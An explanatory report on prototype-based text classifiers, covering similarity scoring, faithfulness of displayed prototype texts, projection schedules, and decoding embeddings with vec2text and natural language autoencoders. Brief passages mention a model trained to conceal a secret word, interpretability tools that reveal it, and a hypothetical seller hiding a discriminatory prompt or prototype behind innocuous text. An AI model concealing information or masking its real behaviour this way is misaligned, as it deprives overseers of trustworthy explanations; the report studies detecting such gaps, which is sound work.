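# How prototypes are represented and shown to users in text models

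## What a prototype is in a text model

A prototype-based text model is a neural network that classifies a text by comparing it with a small set of learned reference points, called prototypes. For example, the model labels a restaurant review negative if the review lies close to prototypes it has learned to associate with complaints. In *Robust Text Classification* (2023), Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues trace the idea to Eleanor Rosch's 1970s research on how people sort things into categories, with some members more central than others.

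Researchers like these models because the comparison that produces the prediction also supplies an explanation, since a user can look at the prototypes that influenced the prediction. But a prototype inside the network is a list of a hundred or more numbers, which nobody can read, so some piece of text has to stand in for it.

The design came from image classifiers, where the stand-in was less of a problem. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network with 15 prototypes to recognise handwritten digits. They drew each prototype as a picture using a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tied each prototype to a patch of a training photograph of a bird. A user can then see that a bird's head resembles the head of a known red-bellied woodpecker,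 with a similarity score of 6.499, and that its wing resembles a known wing, with a score of 4.392. Chen and colleagues compare the model to a "scoring sheet", on which each species gets weighted points for each resemblance. Text models use the same scoring method but could not adopt the pictures.

In this report, a prototype is a vector that the network learns during training and that is meant to be shown to a reader. The word is also used in few-shot learning, where a model must learn a new class from a handful of examples. There, a prototype is usually the average of those examples, and no one expects to look at it.

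### From a text to a class total

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu, Qu and Ren, 2019) extended the method to texts and other sequences with a model named ProSeNet. ProSeNet's computation has few steps, and most later models change only the details.

A prototype model first uses an encoder to turn a text into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. The encoder reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. ProSeNet's encoder is a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and updates a running state; the state after the last token is the embedding. More recent models mostly use transformers such as BERT. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as the embedding and lies in the same space, so the model can measure the distance between them.

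Write *e* for the embedding and *p*ᵢ for prototype number *i*. ProSeNet computes the squared distance between them, dᵢ² = ‖*e* − *p*ᵢ‖², and converts it into a similarity score:

aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

The score is 1 when the two vectors are identical. It falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2, so only fairly close prototypes have much influence.

Nearness alone does not settle the class. The network also learns a class weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class; a model with two classes and 100 prototypes therefore holds 200 weights. Multiplying the similarity score by the class weight gives the prototype's contribution to that class, and adding the contributions of all the prototypes gives the class total:

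total for class c = Σᵢ (weight of prototype i for class c) × aᵢ

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, write the total in the same form and call each product a contribution. The softmax, the last step, turns the totals into probabilities by raising *e* (here the mathematical constant) to the power of each total and dividing each result by their sum. ProSeNet allows no negative class weights, so resemblance to a prototype can raise a class's total but never lower it. Resemblance can still lower the class's probability by adding more to a rival's total.

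The model learns its prototypes during training, together with the encoder, and in many models they start as random numbers. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective has one term that pulls each prototype towards its nearest training text and another that pulls each training text towards its nearest prototype. Ming and Qu added a penalty for prototypes that are too close together, because without it they kept getting near-duplicates once the prototypes outnumbered the classes by more than two or three to one. On short Yelp restaurant reviews, sorted into positive and negative, ProSeNet reached 95.5 per cent accuracy, against 95.6 for an ordinary recurrent network of the same type.

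### The pizza review

Ming and Qu give an example explanation. The model predicts Negative for the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", and two prototypes appear as the reasons. The first three columns below are from their example, and the last is calculated by multiplication.

| Displayed text | Similarity score | Class weight (Negative) | Contribution to Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
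| good food but worst service | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| service is really slow | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

Together the two prototypes add about 1.78 to the Negative total. The first accounts for roughly four fifths of that because it is closer to the input and has a larger weight. Solving the formula for distance gives about 0.61 for the first prototype and 1.10 for the second.

The display leaves out the Positive total. Both prototypes also have a weight for Positive, which the example omits, and any prototype missing from the list may have added to either class. If everything omitted came to zero, the softmax would give Negative a probability of 86 per cent. With the same Negative total, a Positive total of 1 would lower that to 69 per cent, and a Positive total of 1.78 would leave the model undecided. The printed numbers are consistent with all of these cases, so a reader can learn from them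 how much two prototypes added to the Negative total, but not how close the two totals were.

Ming and Qu suggest reading a class weight as the model's confidence in a prototype's label. This reading is loose because the weights have no upper limit. For example, another of their Yelp prototypes, a complaint about slow service and greasy noodles, has a Negative weight of 4.64.

A prototype's influence on a prediction depends on both its similarity score and its class weight, but readers can easily mistake the score alone for influence. In an explanation that Ming and Qu took from the trained Yelp model, three prototypes support a Positive prediction with similarity scores of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50. Multiplying these by their class weights of 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82 gives contributions of 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41, so the prototype least similar to the input contributes the most.

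### Other ways to score

Many models replace exp(−d²) with the cosine, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, tried both distance and cosine on transformer embeddings and considered the cosine more robust because vector length cannot distort it. Sourati and colleagues found no agreement in earlier work, where the experiments differed too much to compare, and treat the choice as a setting to tune. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, let the model learn how much weight to give each embedding dimension in the comparison, which raised accuracy in 13 of their 16 tests.

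The choice of similarity function changes what a printed number means to the reader. If two vectors both have length 1, a cosine of 0.69 corresponds to an exp(−d²) score of only 0.54. Some models don't convert distance to similarity at all. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) feeds distances into the weighted sum, as Li and colleagues had done with images. A large number then means that the input is *unlike* the prototype, and closeness can raise a class's score only if the weight is negative. Anyone who prints such numbers has to say whether a larger one means more or less similar.

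With cosine similarity, the model still multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) split a hotel review into sentences and score each one separately. A sentence about a spotless room has a cosine of 0.92 with a prototype labelled "Cleanliness", whose weight for Positive is 0.95, so it contributes 0.87. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast contribute 0.70 and 0.45, which brings the Positive total to 2.02. The paper gives the Negative total as 0.61 in the diagram's caption but 0.45 in the text. The Positive total is higher in either case.

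*MD-ProTector* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, scores each class by its single most similar prototype instead of adding up contributions from several. Replacing this rule with a weighted blend of each class's prototypes, without retraining, barely changed average recall on two benchmarks and raised it from 86.0 to 88.5 on a third. Under the single-prototype rule, an accurate display needs only one prototype for each class, and listing five as "reasons" would be wrong.

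The newest variant predicts the next token of a text instead of a class. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents models of up to 1.6 billion parameters in which each prediction draws on a few prototypes, chosen by cosine similarity. Each token in the vocabulary is treated as a class. A prototype has a fixed score for every token, and these scores are called its logit signature. Its contribution to a token is the token's score multiplied by the similarity. Given a children's story in which a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", one prototype raises the score for "bit" and another raises the score for "help".

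These models also keep a residual, the part of the input's vector that the active prototypes fail to reproduce, and the residual adds its own amount to every token's total. Ley and colleagues removed each part in turn from a small model trained on such stories. Removing the residual raised the prediction error (cross-entropy, normally about 1.25) by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08. That model's predictions therefore depend much more on the prototypes, but a display that lists only prototypes still leaves out the residual's contribution.

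### Vector, displayed text and printed numbers

The line "0.69 × good food but worst service (Negative 2.1)" combines a vector, a text and two numbers in what looks like a single object. Much of the difficulty in designing a display comes from combining them.

The model uses the vector to make its prediction. The similarity score of 0.69 and the weight of 2.1 belong to the vector. The displayed text, "good food but worst service", is for the reader. If a designer replaced it with unrelated text and left the vector unchanged, the prediction and both numbers would stay the same.

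ProSeNet uses projection, which sets each prototype vector equal to the embedding of a real training text, so the displayed text at least corresponds to the vector. Other models show the nearest training text without moving the vector. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between the vector and the embedding of the displayed text in two such models, one of them PROTOTEX, and found it was greater than zero for every prototype.

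ProSeNet measures one distance between two points, each representing a whole text, and does not pair phrases within them. Ming and Qu note that the match between the texts comes from a learned distance, not strict pattern matching. But even when text and vector match, the layout will lead most people to pair "pizza is good" with "good food" and "extremely slow" with "worst service", and to take 0.69 as a grade for the pairing.

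### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the computation that produced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model made it.

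Asking users whether an explanation makes sense does not establish whether it reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. For the same reason, readers who find "good food but worst service" a sensible match for the pizza review have judged only whether the match is plausible.

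In Das and colleagues' prototype model, a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction, so a contribution of 1.45 is what that prototype's vector added. The layer does not guarantee that the training text shown next to the number is a faithful explanation, because the text takes no part in the computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues rightly reject, on this ground, Das and colleagues' claim that the linear layer makes their explanations "faithful by design". Prototype models have a reputation for being faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that any such claim needs testing.

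Wei and colleagues' hotel model is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a large language model and then used to explain it. On average, it reproduces the larger model's answer about 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, even a perfect account of the surrogate explains a decision that the larger model did not make.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no. This suits prototypes well, because the distance between a prototype's vector and the text displayed for it can vary, as can the share of a class total that the listed prototypes account for.

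### The choices in a display

The builder of a display has to choose which prototypes to list, which text represents each one, and how much of that text to show, and then check the result against the model. Anyone evaluating the display has to find out how the builder made those choices.

The simplest way to display a prototype is to show a whole training text or sentence whose embedding lies at or near the prototype vector. A shorter display shows a phrase, or a training text with some of its tokens removed. Fanconi and colleagues keep the whole sentence and mark the most important words in both the prototype's text and the input. Das and colleagues show a group of training examples, ranked by their distance from the prototype. A written label, such as "Cleanliness", can also replace the examples. For models that predict the next token, Ley and colleagues can also list the words that a prototype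 makes more likely.

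## Why a prototype vector cannot simply be turned back into words

Most of these displays take their words from the training data, or from a label written by a person or program. A more direct display would decode the prototype vector itself into text. Li and colleagues decoded prototypes into images of handwritten digits, but the builders of text models who considered decoding rejected it. Privacy researchers have since shown that an attacker can recover whole sentences from stored embeddings, so the reasons for rejecting it should be reexamined.

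### Tokens, texts and the space between them

An image decoder turns a vector into a grid of pixel brightnesses. If every pixel comes out slightly too dark, a 7 still looks like a 7. A text decoder has to choose one token at each position, so a small error in the vector can change the meaning. Suppose it is decoding the prototype shown earlier as "good food but worst service", and at the fourth position it gives "worst" a probability of 0.40 and "best" a probability of 0.35. A small error could make it choose "best" instead, and the display would then show praise for a prototype that counts towards Negative.

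Searching all possible texts for the one whose embedding is nearest to the prototype is infeasible, because there are far too many to encode and compare. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T possible texts of length T. BERT's vocabulary has roughly 30,000 tokens, which gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible texts of length ten.

The encoder also makes decoding harder by discarding information. ProSeNet is trained to separate good reviews from bad ones, which doesn't require its embeddings to preserve whether the soup or the noodles came late. Reviews that differ only in such details can have nearly identical embeddings. A vector near those embeddings then matches many possible texts about equally well, and a decoder that outputs one of them adds details that the vector doesn't specify.

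All of this applies even to the embedding of a real sentence, but a learned prototype may not be the embedding of any text. Texts are discrete, so their embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space, and almost every point in that space corresponds to no text. Training moves a prototype to wherever the loss is lowest. That point may lie between the embeddings of a complaint about slow waiters and a complaint about cold food, and there may be no sentence with exactly that embedding. Even the closest text would then only approximate the prototype.

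### Decoders that builders dropped

Li and colleagues trained their decoder together with the rest of the network. They added a reconstruction loss to the training objective, which penalised differences between each training image and the version the decoder rebuilt from its embedding. The same decoder could then turn the prototypes into images.

Ming, Qu and colleagues considered using a decoder in ProSeNet but rejected the idea. They wrote that a decoder might not turn prototypes into meaningful sequences, and that training one alongside the classifier would take a lot of computation. They projected the prototypes onto real training texts instead.

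xSPELLS explains a text classifier's decision with new texts generated by an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The classifier puts some of these texts in the same class as the input and others in the opposite class. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) prints xSPELLS's output for the Amazon review "i love this story". The same-class examples include "i love something" and "i am looking to love the garden to a beautiful story". For a review of a French textbook, *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) prints the xSPELLS text "excellent summer for the field bible!" *XPROAX* (2021) calls many xSPELLS texts meaningless and singles out "lousy range only". All three papers promote rival methods and may have picked bad cases, but the printed texts are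 plainly poor. They mostly keep the input's sentiment but lose its sense, as one would expect when a decoder has to make up the details.

Das and colleagues tried a reconstruction loss in PROTOTEX but left it out because, according to a footnote in their paper, it made training unstable. The footnote does not describe how training failed or which remedies they tried, so it is weak evidence that the approach cannot work, though it may well have discouraged others.

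Friedrich and colleagues wrote that prototypes "cannot simply be decoded" because the embedding space and textual data are categorical and not continuous. The wording is loose, since the embedding space is continuous and only the text is categorical, but the mismatch is real. For whole-sentence prototypes, they instead used the nearest training text, as Ming, Qu and colleagues had.

In 2025 Koulogeorge and colleagues listed as a limitation that language-model embeddings "cannot be directly translated back into discrete words", and said that progress on this would resolve one of the main sources of unfaithful prototype explanations. However, a method for recovering text from embeddings had already been public for more than a year.

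### Recovering a text from its embedding

Many companies store embeddings of their documents with an outside service but keep the documents to themselves. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the service could work out the text from the embeddings.

Their program, vec2text, guesses a text and then repeatedly corrects it. One language model takes the target embedding and generates a first guess. The program runs that guess through the encoder to get its embedding, and a second language model, the corrector, writes a revised guess. The encoding and correction repeat for up to 50 rounds. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction study, lists the corrector's inputs as the target embedding, the embedding of the current guess, the difference between them, and the word-level embeddings of the guess. The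 difference gives the direction in which the guess's embedding still has to move.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birthplace and date (Erlangen, 11 August 1974), and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess corrected the year and added that he was a painter. The day and town were still wrong, but the similarity rose to 0.99. The third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

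On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 41 per cent of the passages word for word. That rose to 92 per cent when the program kept the several candidates closest to the target at each round. In a separate comparison, a corrector that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52.0 per cent of passages exactly, against 4.2 per cent for one that did not. Starting from a string of random tokens led to almost as many exact recoveries as starting from a sensible first guess.

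The search can work despite the number of possible texts because each re-encoding shows how far off the current guess is, so most texts never have to be tried. Morris and colleagues also found no sign that different texts with nearly identical embeddings caused problems. Such texts may cause more problems with a prototype model. The encoders they attacked were general-purpose ones of the kind used for search, which have to distinguish similar documents, whereas an encoder trained to sort reviews into two classes has less need to.

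Text length still seriously limits recovery. With an OpenAI encoder, vec2text recovered 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages exactly but only 8.0 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. Newer encoders have not removed this limit. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the method on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction. They got their best results with a current OpenAI encoder, recovering 47.4 per cent of health questions and 24.5 per cent of general instructions exactly. They suggest that stock phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have made the health questions easier. Restaurant reviews, which are also short and repetitive, might be easier to recover for the same reason.

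An inverter of this kind works only with the encoder whose embeddings it was trained on, so anyone who fine-tunes an encoder for a prototype model would have to train a new inverter. This training took Elaasar and Lopes between 32 and 62 hours on five GPUs for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents ZSInvert, which avoids this retraining. A general language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the program keeps those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding. A separate correction model then revises the result.

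A search can find text whose embedding is close to the target but which has almost none of the original phrasing. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) tested attacks on embeddings with added noise. ZSInvert produced texts with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.96, but their BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words and equals 1 for identical texts, was only about 0.01.

Koulogeorge and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong for short, real texts. A builder who has a trained inverter and can query the encoder repeatedly can often reconstruct a sentence from its embedding.

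### When the vector belongs to no text

Every successful inversion so far started from the embedding of a real text, so the inverter only had to recover that text. When training leaves a prototype between the embeddings of real texts, there is no original text to recover.

Morris and colleagues tested random noise as a defence against vec2text, and their results suggest that the decoder is fragile away from real embeddings. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in an embedding cut the BLEU score of the recovered texts to 13 per cent of its original level. In an embedding of 768 numbers and length 1, noise of that size moves the vector by about 0.28 and leaves its cosine with the original at about 0.96. A learned prototype could easily lie that far from the nearest text. Search on the same noisy embeddings lost only about 2 per cent of its quality, so showing a neighbouring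 text is more practical than decoding the prototype, because noise of this size barely affects the ranking of nearest texts.

The inverter in that test was trained only on clean embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* recovers considerably more of the text by accounting for the noise. But removing noise requires an underlying clean embedding, which a prototype doesn't have. Decoders tested on vectors that never came from a text are more relevant to prototypes.

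Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, built such a decoder for summaries of clinical trials. They trained a small adapter network to convert an embedding into a form a language model can read in place of a word, and fine-tuned the language model to write the corresponding summary. They then averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs of summaries and decoded the results, which belonged to no trial. When they re-encoded the decoded texts, the average cosine similarity to the averaged embedding was 0.83 for their best versions, against 0.87 when they started from embeddings of real summaries. Two medically qualified judges, both co-authors, tried to tell the invented trials from real ones. They mistook the invented trial for the real one in 44 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

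This is the best evidence that decoding can work between texts, and it is encouraging for anyone with a large, uniform training set. But the decoder's fluent prose contains a good deal of invented detail, even when the embeddings come from real summaries. It turned 463 patients into 1,000 and replaced the drug tropisetron with the related granisetron. An automated grader gave the texts 0.92 for fluency but only 0.34 for describing the same trial as the original. A reader shown such a text as a prototype could not tell which details came from the vector. Ondov and colleagues also regard models of this type as specific to one corpus, so a builder would have to train one on the classifier's own data. Training theirs took about 13 hours on a single GPU.

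A different approach describes a vector in words without trying to recover a source text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pair of models that work on activations, the vectors inside a large language model. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training scores the pair on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

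In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested these models on vectors made by arithmetic from word analogies, such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". Across four language models, between 80 and 87 per cent of the descriptions contained the expected word when the vectors came from the position of the word itself. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The result held when they kept only the analogies in which the third word, here "woman", never produced the answer by itself. A verbalizer's description can therefore contain something correct about a vector that no text produced. But the measure counts a description as a success if it includes the expected word, whatever else it contains.

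*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that averaging activations can help or hurt the descriptions decoded from them. In one test, a model had learned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed it mostly at one position in the text. Averaging over a wider stretch of activations made the descriptions reveal the word less often. In another test, the model had made up a fact, and traces of this ran through a whole passage. There, wider averages helped until they extended beyond the passage. If this comparison holds for a prototype surrounded by fifty complaints, what the complaints share should be easier to decode than any particular dish or waiter. Training the autoencoder partly on averaged activations improved its results on wide averages, and a builder could likewise train partly on averages of training embeddings.

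None of these experiments decoded the prototypes of a trained classifier. They show that a decoder can handle some vectors that match no text, particularly simple combinations of vectors from real texts, but that its output can capture the theme while getting details wrong. The builder has to measure whether that is good enough for a given prototype.

### Re-encoding the decoded text

The gap, *g*, is the distance between the prototype vector and the vector that the classifier's own encoder produces from the decoded text, using the same settings as the classifier.

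For ProSeNet's score, exp(−d²), a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a score of 0.96 and a gap of 0.5 to a score of 0.78. The same gap can have a larger effect on the scores of other inputs. If the gap is 0.2, an input at a distance of 1 from the decoded text could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 from the actual prototype, so its similarity score could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.24. With the class weight of 2.1 from the pizza example, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.11 to 0.50, and a reader who judged the match from the displayed text could not tell where in that range it fell.

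This error is limited because the curve exp(−d²) is never steeper than about 0.86. A gap of *g* can therefore change a similarity score by at most 0.86 × *g*, and a contribution by at most that amount times the class weight. For a gap of 0.2 and a weight of 2.1, the limit is 0.36. A builder can set a tolerable error in advance and reject any decoded text whose gap could cause a larger one. Models that use cosine similarity need an equivalent check based on cosines.

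The gap also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the distance from the prototype to its nearest training text. If that training text is closer to the prototype than the decoded text is, decoding has made the display less accurate. A program like vec2text could avoid this by starting from the nearest training text and accepting only revisions that reduce the gap. Vec2text already applies such a rule when it searches with several candidates, and Morris and colleagues' results with random starting texts suggest that starting from a training text would do little harm.

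A builder can summarise the gaps across a whole set of prototypes with the fraction of variance explained, which Blasi Núñez and colleagues use for activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared distance of the training embeddings from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, while 0 means the gaps are as large as the ordinary spread of the training data.

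A description can be wrong even when the gap is small. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding a vector from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the vector, not that it describes the vector correctly. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports their argument. The researchers started one autoencoder from deliberately bad guesses, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as accurately as one that started from sensible guesses, but 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

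Prototype builders are in a better position than this result suggests. The two models in a natural language autoencoder are trained together, so they can develop a private code in which "dogs" stands for baking. A classifier's encoder is not trained with the decoder, so the two do not share such a code. If a decoded text re-encodes to a point very near the prototype, the classifier treats that text almost as it treats the prototype, however odd the text looks.

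A reader can still misinterpret a decoded text that closely matches the vector. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.99 but the wrong birthplace, so someone who saw only that text could reasonably conclude that the town mattered. Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic looks for recurring themes in its descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and this approach also suits decoded prototypes. A builder can decode the vector several times, keep the texts with small gaps and look for what they have in common. If one mentions soup and another noodles, but all of them include a complaint about waiting, the waiting is the safer interpretation.

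### Many vectors, one nearest text

Replacing a vector with its nearest words can also go badly wrong. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies continuous prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed in front of a language model's input to make it perform a task. Researchers usually read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. The paper examines whether the resulting words have anything to do with the task.

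In one experiment, researchers trained prompts for five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The training objective rewarded accuracy and penalised distance from the embedding of a text chosen in advance. They used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and the rest were random sentences. When converted back into words, the trained prompts had about 94 per cent word overlap with the chosen text, averaged over the tasks, and they lost less than 2 per cent of their accuracy. One prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale converted, word for word, into computer code that keeps a number within a range. Its accuracy was 50.5 per cent, while prompts trained without the constraint averaged 50.3. Forcing prompts to read as correct descriptions of their tasks reduced accuracy about as much as forcing them to read as irrelevant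 text.

Khashabi and colleagues offer two explanations. First, each token has a region of the space containing all the points nearer to it than to any other token, so infinitely many vectors read back as the same word. Second, the prompt enters at the first layer of a deep network, so small movements within a region can produce very different behaviour at the output. The effect was stronger in larger models, with the loss of accuracy falling from 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest.

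The first explanation also applies to prototypes. Each training text has its own region, and every prototype in that region would get the same displayed text, whether it lay close to the text's embedding or at the region's edge. The second explanation applies much less well. A prototype comes after the deep network and affects the prediction only through a similarity score and a class weight, so the ceiling of 0.86 × *g* applies. Two prototypes very close to the same text must behave almost alike, which is not true of two prompts.

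Khashabi and colleagues also trained their prompts to move towards misleading words, whereas prototype models usually pull each prototype towards a real training text. They matched words one vector at a time, while a prototype model typically matches a whole text at once. Their experiment shows that nearest words *can* mislead badly, but it gives little evidence of how often they do so in a prototype model that wasn't trained to mislead.

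The gap between a prototype and its displayed text matters more when good faith is in doubt. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, while the words nearest to the prompt describe a harmless task. A seller of a prototype model could try something similar by displaying innocuous text that is far from the actual prototype. The deception would require a large gap, which a customer with access to the encoder and the prototype vectors could measure.

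## Showing a whole training text or sentence

Most builders show a text from the training data rather than decode the prototype vector. A person wrote that text, so it usually reads naturally, and the builder can measure how far its embedding is from the prototype vector. Projection removes that distance by moving the vector onto the text's embedding. Nearest-neighbour labelling leaves the vector unchanged and uses the text as its label.

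### Finding the nearest text

Both methods begin with the same search. The builder runs every training text through the encoder, stores the embeddings, and picks the closest one for each prototype vector. Under nearest-neighbour labelling the work ends there, and the model's predictions stay exactly as they were. Projection adds one assignment:

*p*ᵢ ← the embedding of the training text nearest to *p*ᵢ

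From then on the model compares inputs with the embedding of a real text, and the reader sees that same text.

The search itself takes little computation. Ming, Qu and colleagues trained ProSeNet on about 64,000 short Yelp reviews with 100 prototypes, so the search requires 6.4 million distance calculations, which is much less work than running the reviews through the encoder. To save computation, they projected only once every four epochs (passes through the training data).

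The search for the nearest training text can return the wrong one if dropout is left on. Dropout, which Ming, Qu and colleagues used in training, sets a random share of the network's numbers to zero at each step, so the same review gets a different embedding every time. The search can also return the wrong text if it doesn't use the model's own measure of closeness. Fanconi and colleagues' model learns how much each embedding dimension counts, so the text nearest by ordinary distance may not be the one it scores as most similar.

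Builders also have to decide which training texts can represent each prototype. Chen and colleagues, in their image model, assign each prototype to a class in advance and search only that class's examples. Fanconi and colleagues do the same with sentences, while ProSeNet searches the whole training set. Restricting the search prevents a five-star review from being shown for a prototype that counts towards Negative. But the nearest text in the right class may be farther away than the nearest text overall, so the prototype's vector may have to move farther.

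Several prototypes can have the same text. Das and colleagues looked up the five nearest training sentences for each of PROTOTEX's 20 prototypes. One version of the model returned only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100, and normalising the distances raised the count to 88. Two prototypes projected onto the same text become the same vector. In a model that adds up the prototypes' contributions, the builder can merge them by adding their class weights without changing any prediction.

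### A gap in two dimensions

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows the problem with not moving the prototype vector to the embedding of its nearest training text. The prototype vector is (1.0, 1.0), the nearest training text has the embedding (1.6, 0.8), and a new input has the embedding (0.6, 1.2). The model uses ProSeNet's score, exp(−d²).

The squared distance from the input to the prototype is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, which gives a score of 0.82. The squared distance from the input to the displayed text is 1.0² + 0.4² = 1.16, which gives a score of 0.31. A reader who sees "0.82" beside the displayed text will think it is the score for the input and that text, which is actually 0.31.

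The error can also run the other way. An input at (1.8, 0.7) lies almost on top of the displayed text.

| Input | Score against the prototype vector | Score against the displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1.2) | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| (1.8, 0.7) | 0.48 | 0.95 |

In the second row the reader sees two near-identical texts and a middling score, and may decide that the model is broken.

The first input is close to the worst case, because it and the displayed text lie on nearly opposite sides of the prototype. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular. If the directions from the prototype to the input and to the text are exactly perpendicular, the squared distances add, so the input's score against the text equals its score against the prototype multiplied by the prototype's score against the text. Here the prototype scores exp(−0.40) = 0.67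 against its text, so an input that scores 0.82 against the prototype would typically score 0.82 × 0.67 = 0.55 against the text. A builder who prefers not to project can print the 0.67 beside the displayed text to show how well the text represents the prototype.

Projection would move the prototype to (1.6, 0.8), and the model would give the first input a score of 0.31. The display would then be accurate because the model had changed to fit it. If the prototype's class weight is 2.1, its contribution would fall from 1.72 to 0.66. If no other prototype adds to that class and the rival class has a total of 1.2, the prediction would change to the rival class.

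### When to project

A displayed text matches its prototype exactly only if neither the prototypes nor the encoder change after the last projection. When training resumes after a projection, gradient descent, which adjusts the network to reduce its errors, moves the prototypes away from their texts again. If it also adjusts the encoder, the texts' embeddings move too.

ProSeNet alternates between four epochs of gradient descent and a projection. Ming, Qu and colleagues report the length of three of their training runs, which were 24 epochs on car faults, 36 on heartbeats and 40 on proteins. All three are multiples of four, so training could have ended on a projection, although they do not say so. Ending on a projection makes the text match the vector but leaves the class weights tuned to the prototypes' previous positions.

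Chen and colleagues instead train the encoder and prototypes first, then project the prototypes, and then train the final layer. Retraining the final layer cannot break the match between a prototype and the training data it was projected onto, because it adjusts the class weights that multiply the similarity scores without changing the prototype vectors. Friedrich and colleagues follow this order in Proto-Trex, their transformer-based model, when a prototype represents a whole sentence or review. They project each prototype onto its nearest training text and then fine-tune the final layer to suit the prototypes' new positions.

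Friedrich and colleagues found projection unsuitable for prototypes built from individual words and used nearest-neighbour labelling instead. Two Proto-Trex displays can therefore look alike even if only one shows text that was used in the computation.

In "This Reads Like That", Fanconi and colleagues project the prototypes onto training texts at intervals during training. They then project once more and hold the prototypes fixed for the last three epochs, while the class weights can still adjust. Each prototype will still match its text at the end only if the encoder is also unchanged during those epochs, since otherwise the text's embedding would move away from the fixed prototype.

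For prototypes that a user has edited, Ming, Qu and colleagues keep the text fixed and, at every training step, set the prototype vector to the current encoder's output for that text. This keeps the vector matched to the text, so this phase of training needs no projection.

Koulogeorge and colleagues project after training and do not adjust the class weights afterward. To judge a display, a reader needs to know which step came last, but the published description may not make this clear. For example, the text of the paper on ProtoryNet, a model that compares single sentences with prototypes, describes a projection every ten epochs, but the pseudocode has a single projection as the last step, after all the retraining. If the pseudocode is correct, no layer adapts to the projected prototypes.

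Whatever the schedule, the simplest check is to encode each displayed text again with the finished model and measure its distance from the stored prototype vector. After a proper projection, that distance is zero, apart from rounding error.

### Moving towards an average

A softer method moves each prototype close to several training sentences without making it identical to any of them. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) first encodes every training sentence and clusters the embeddings. It keeps the 50 sentences nearest the centre of each cluster as candidates, which removes odd or badly written sentences before it moves any prototype towards them.

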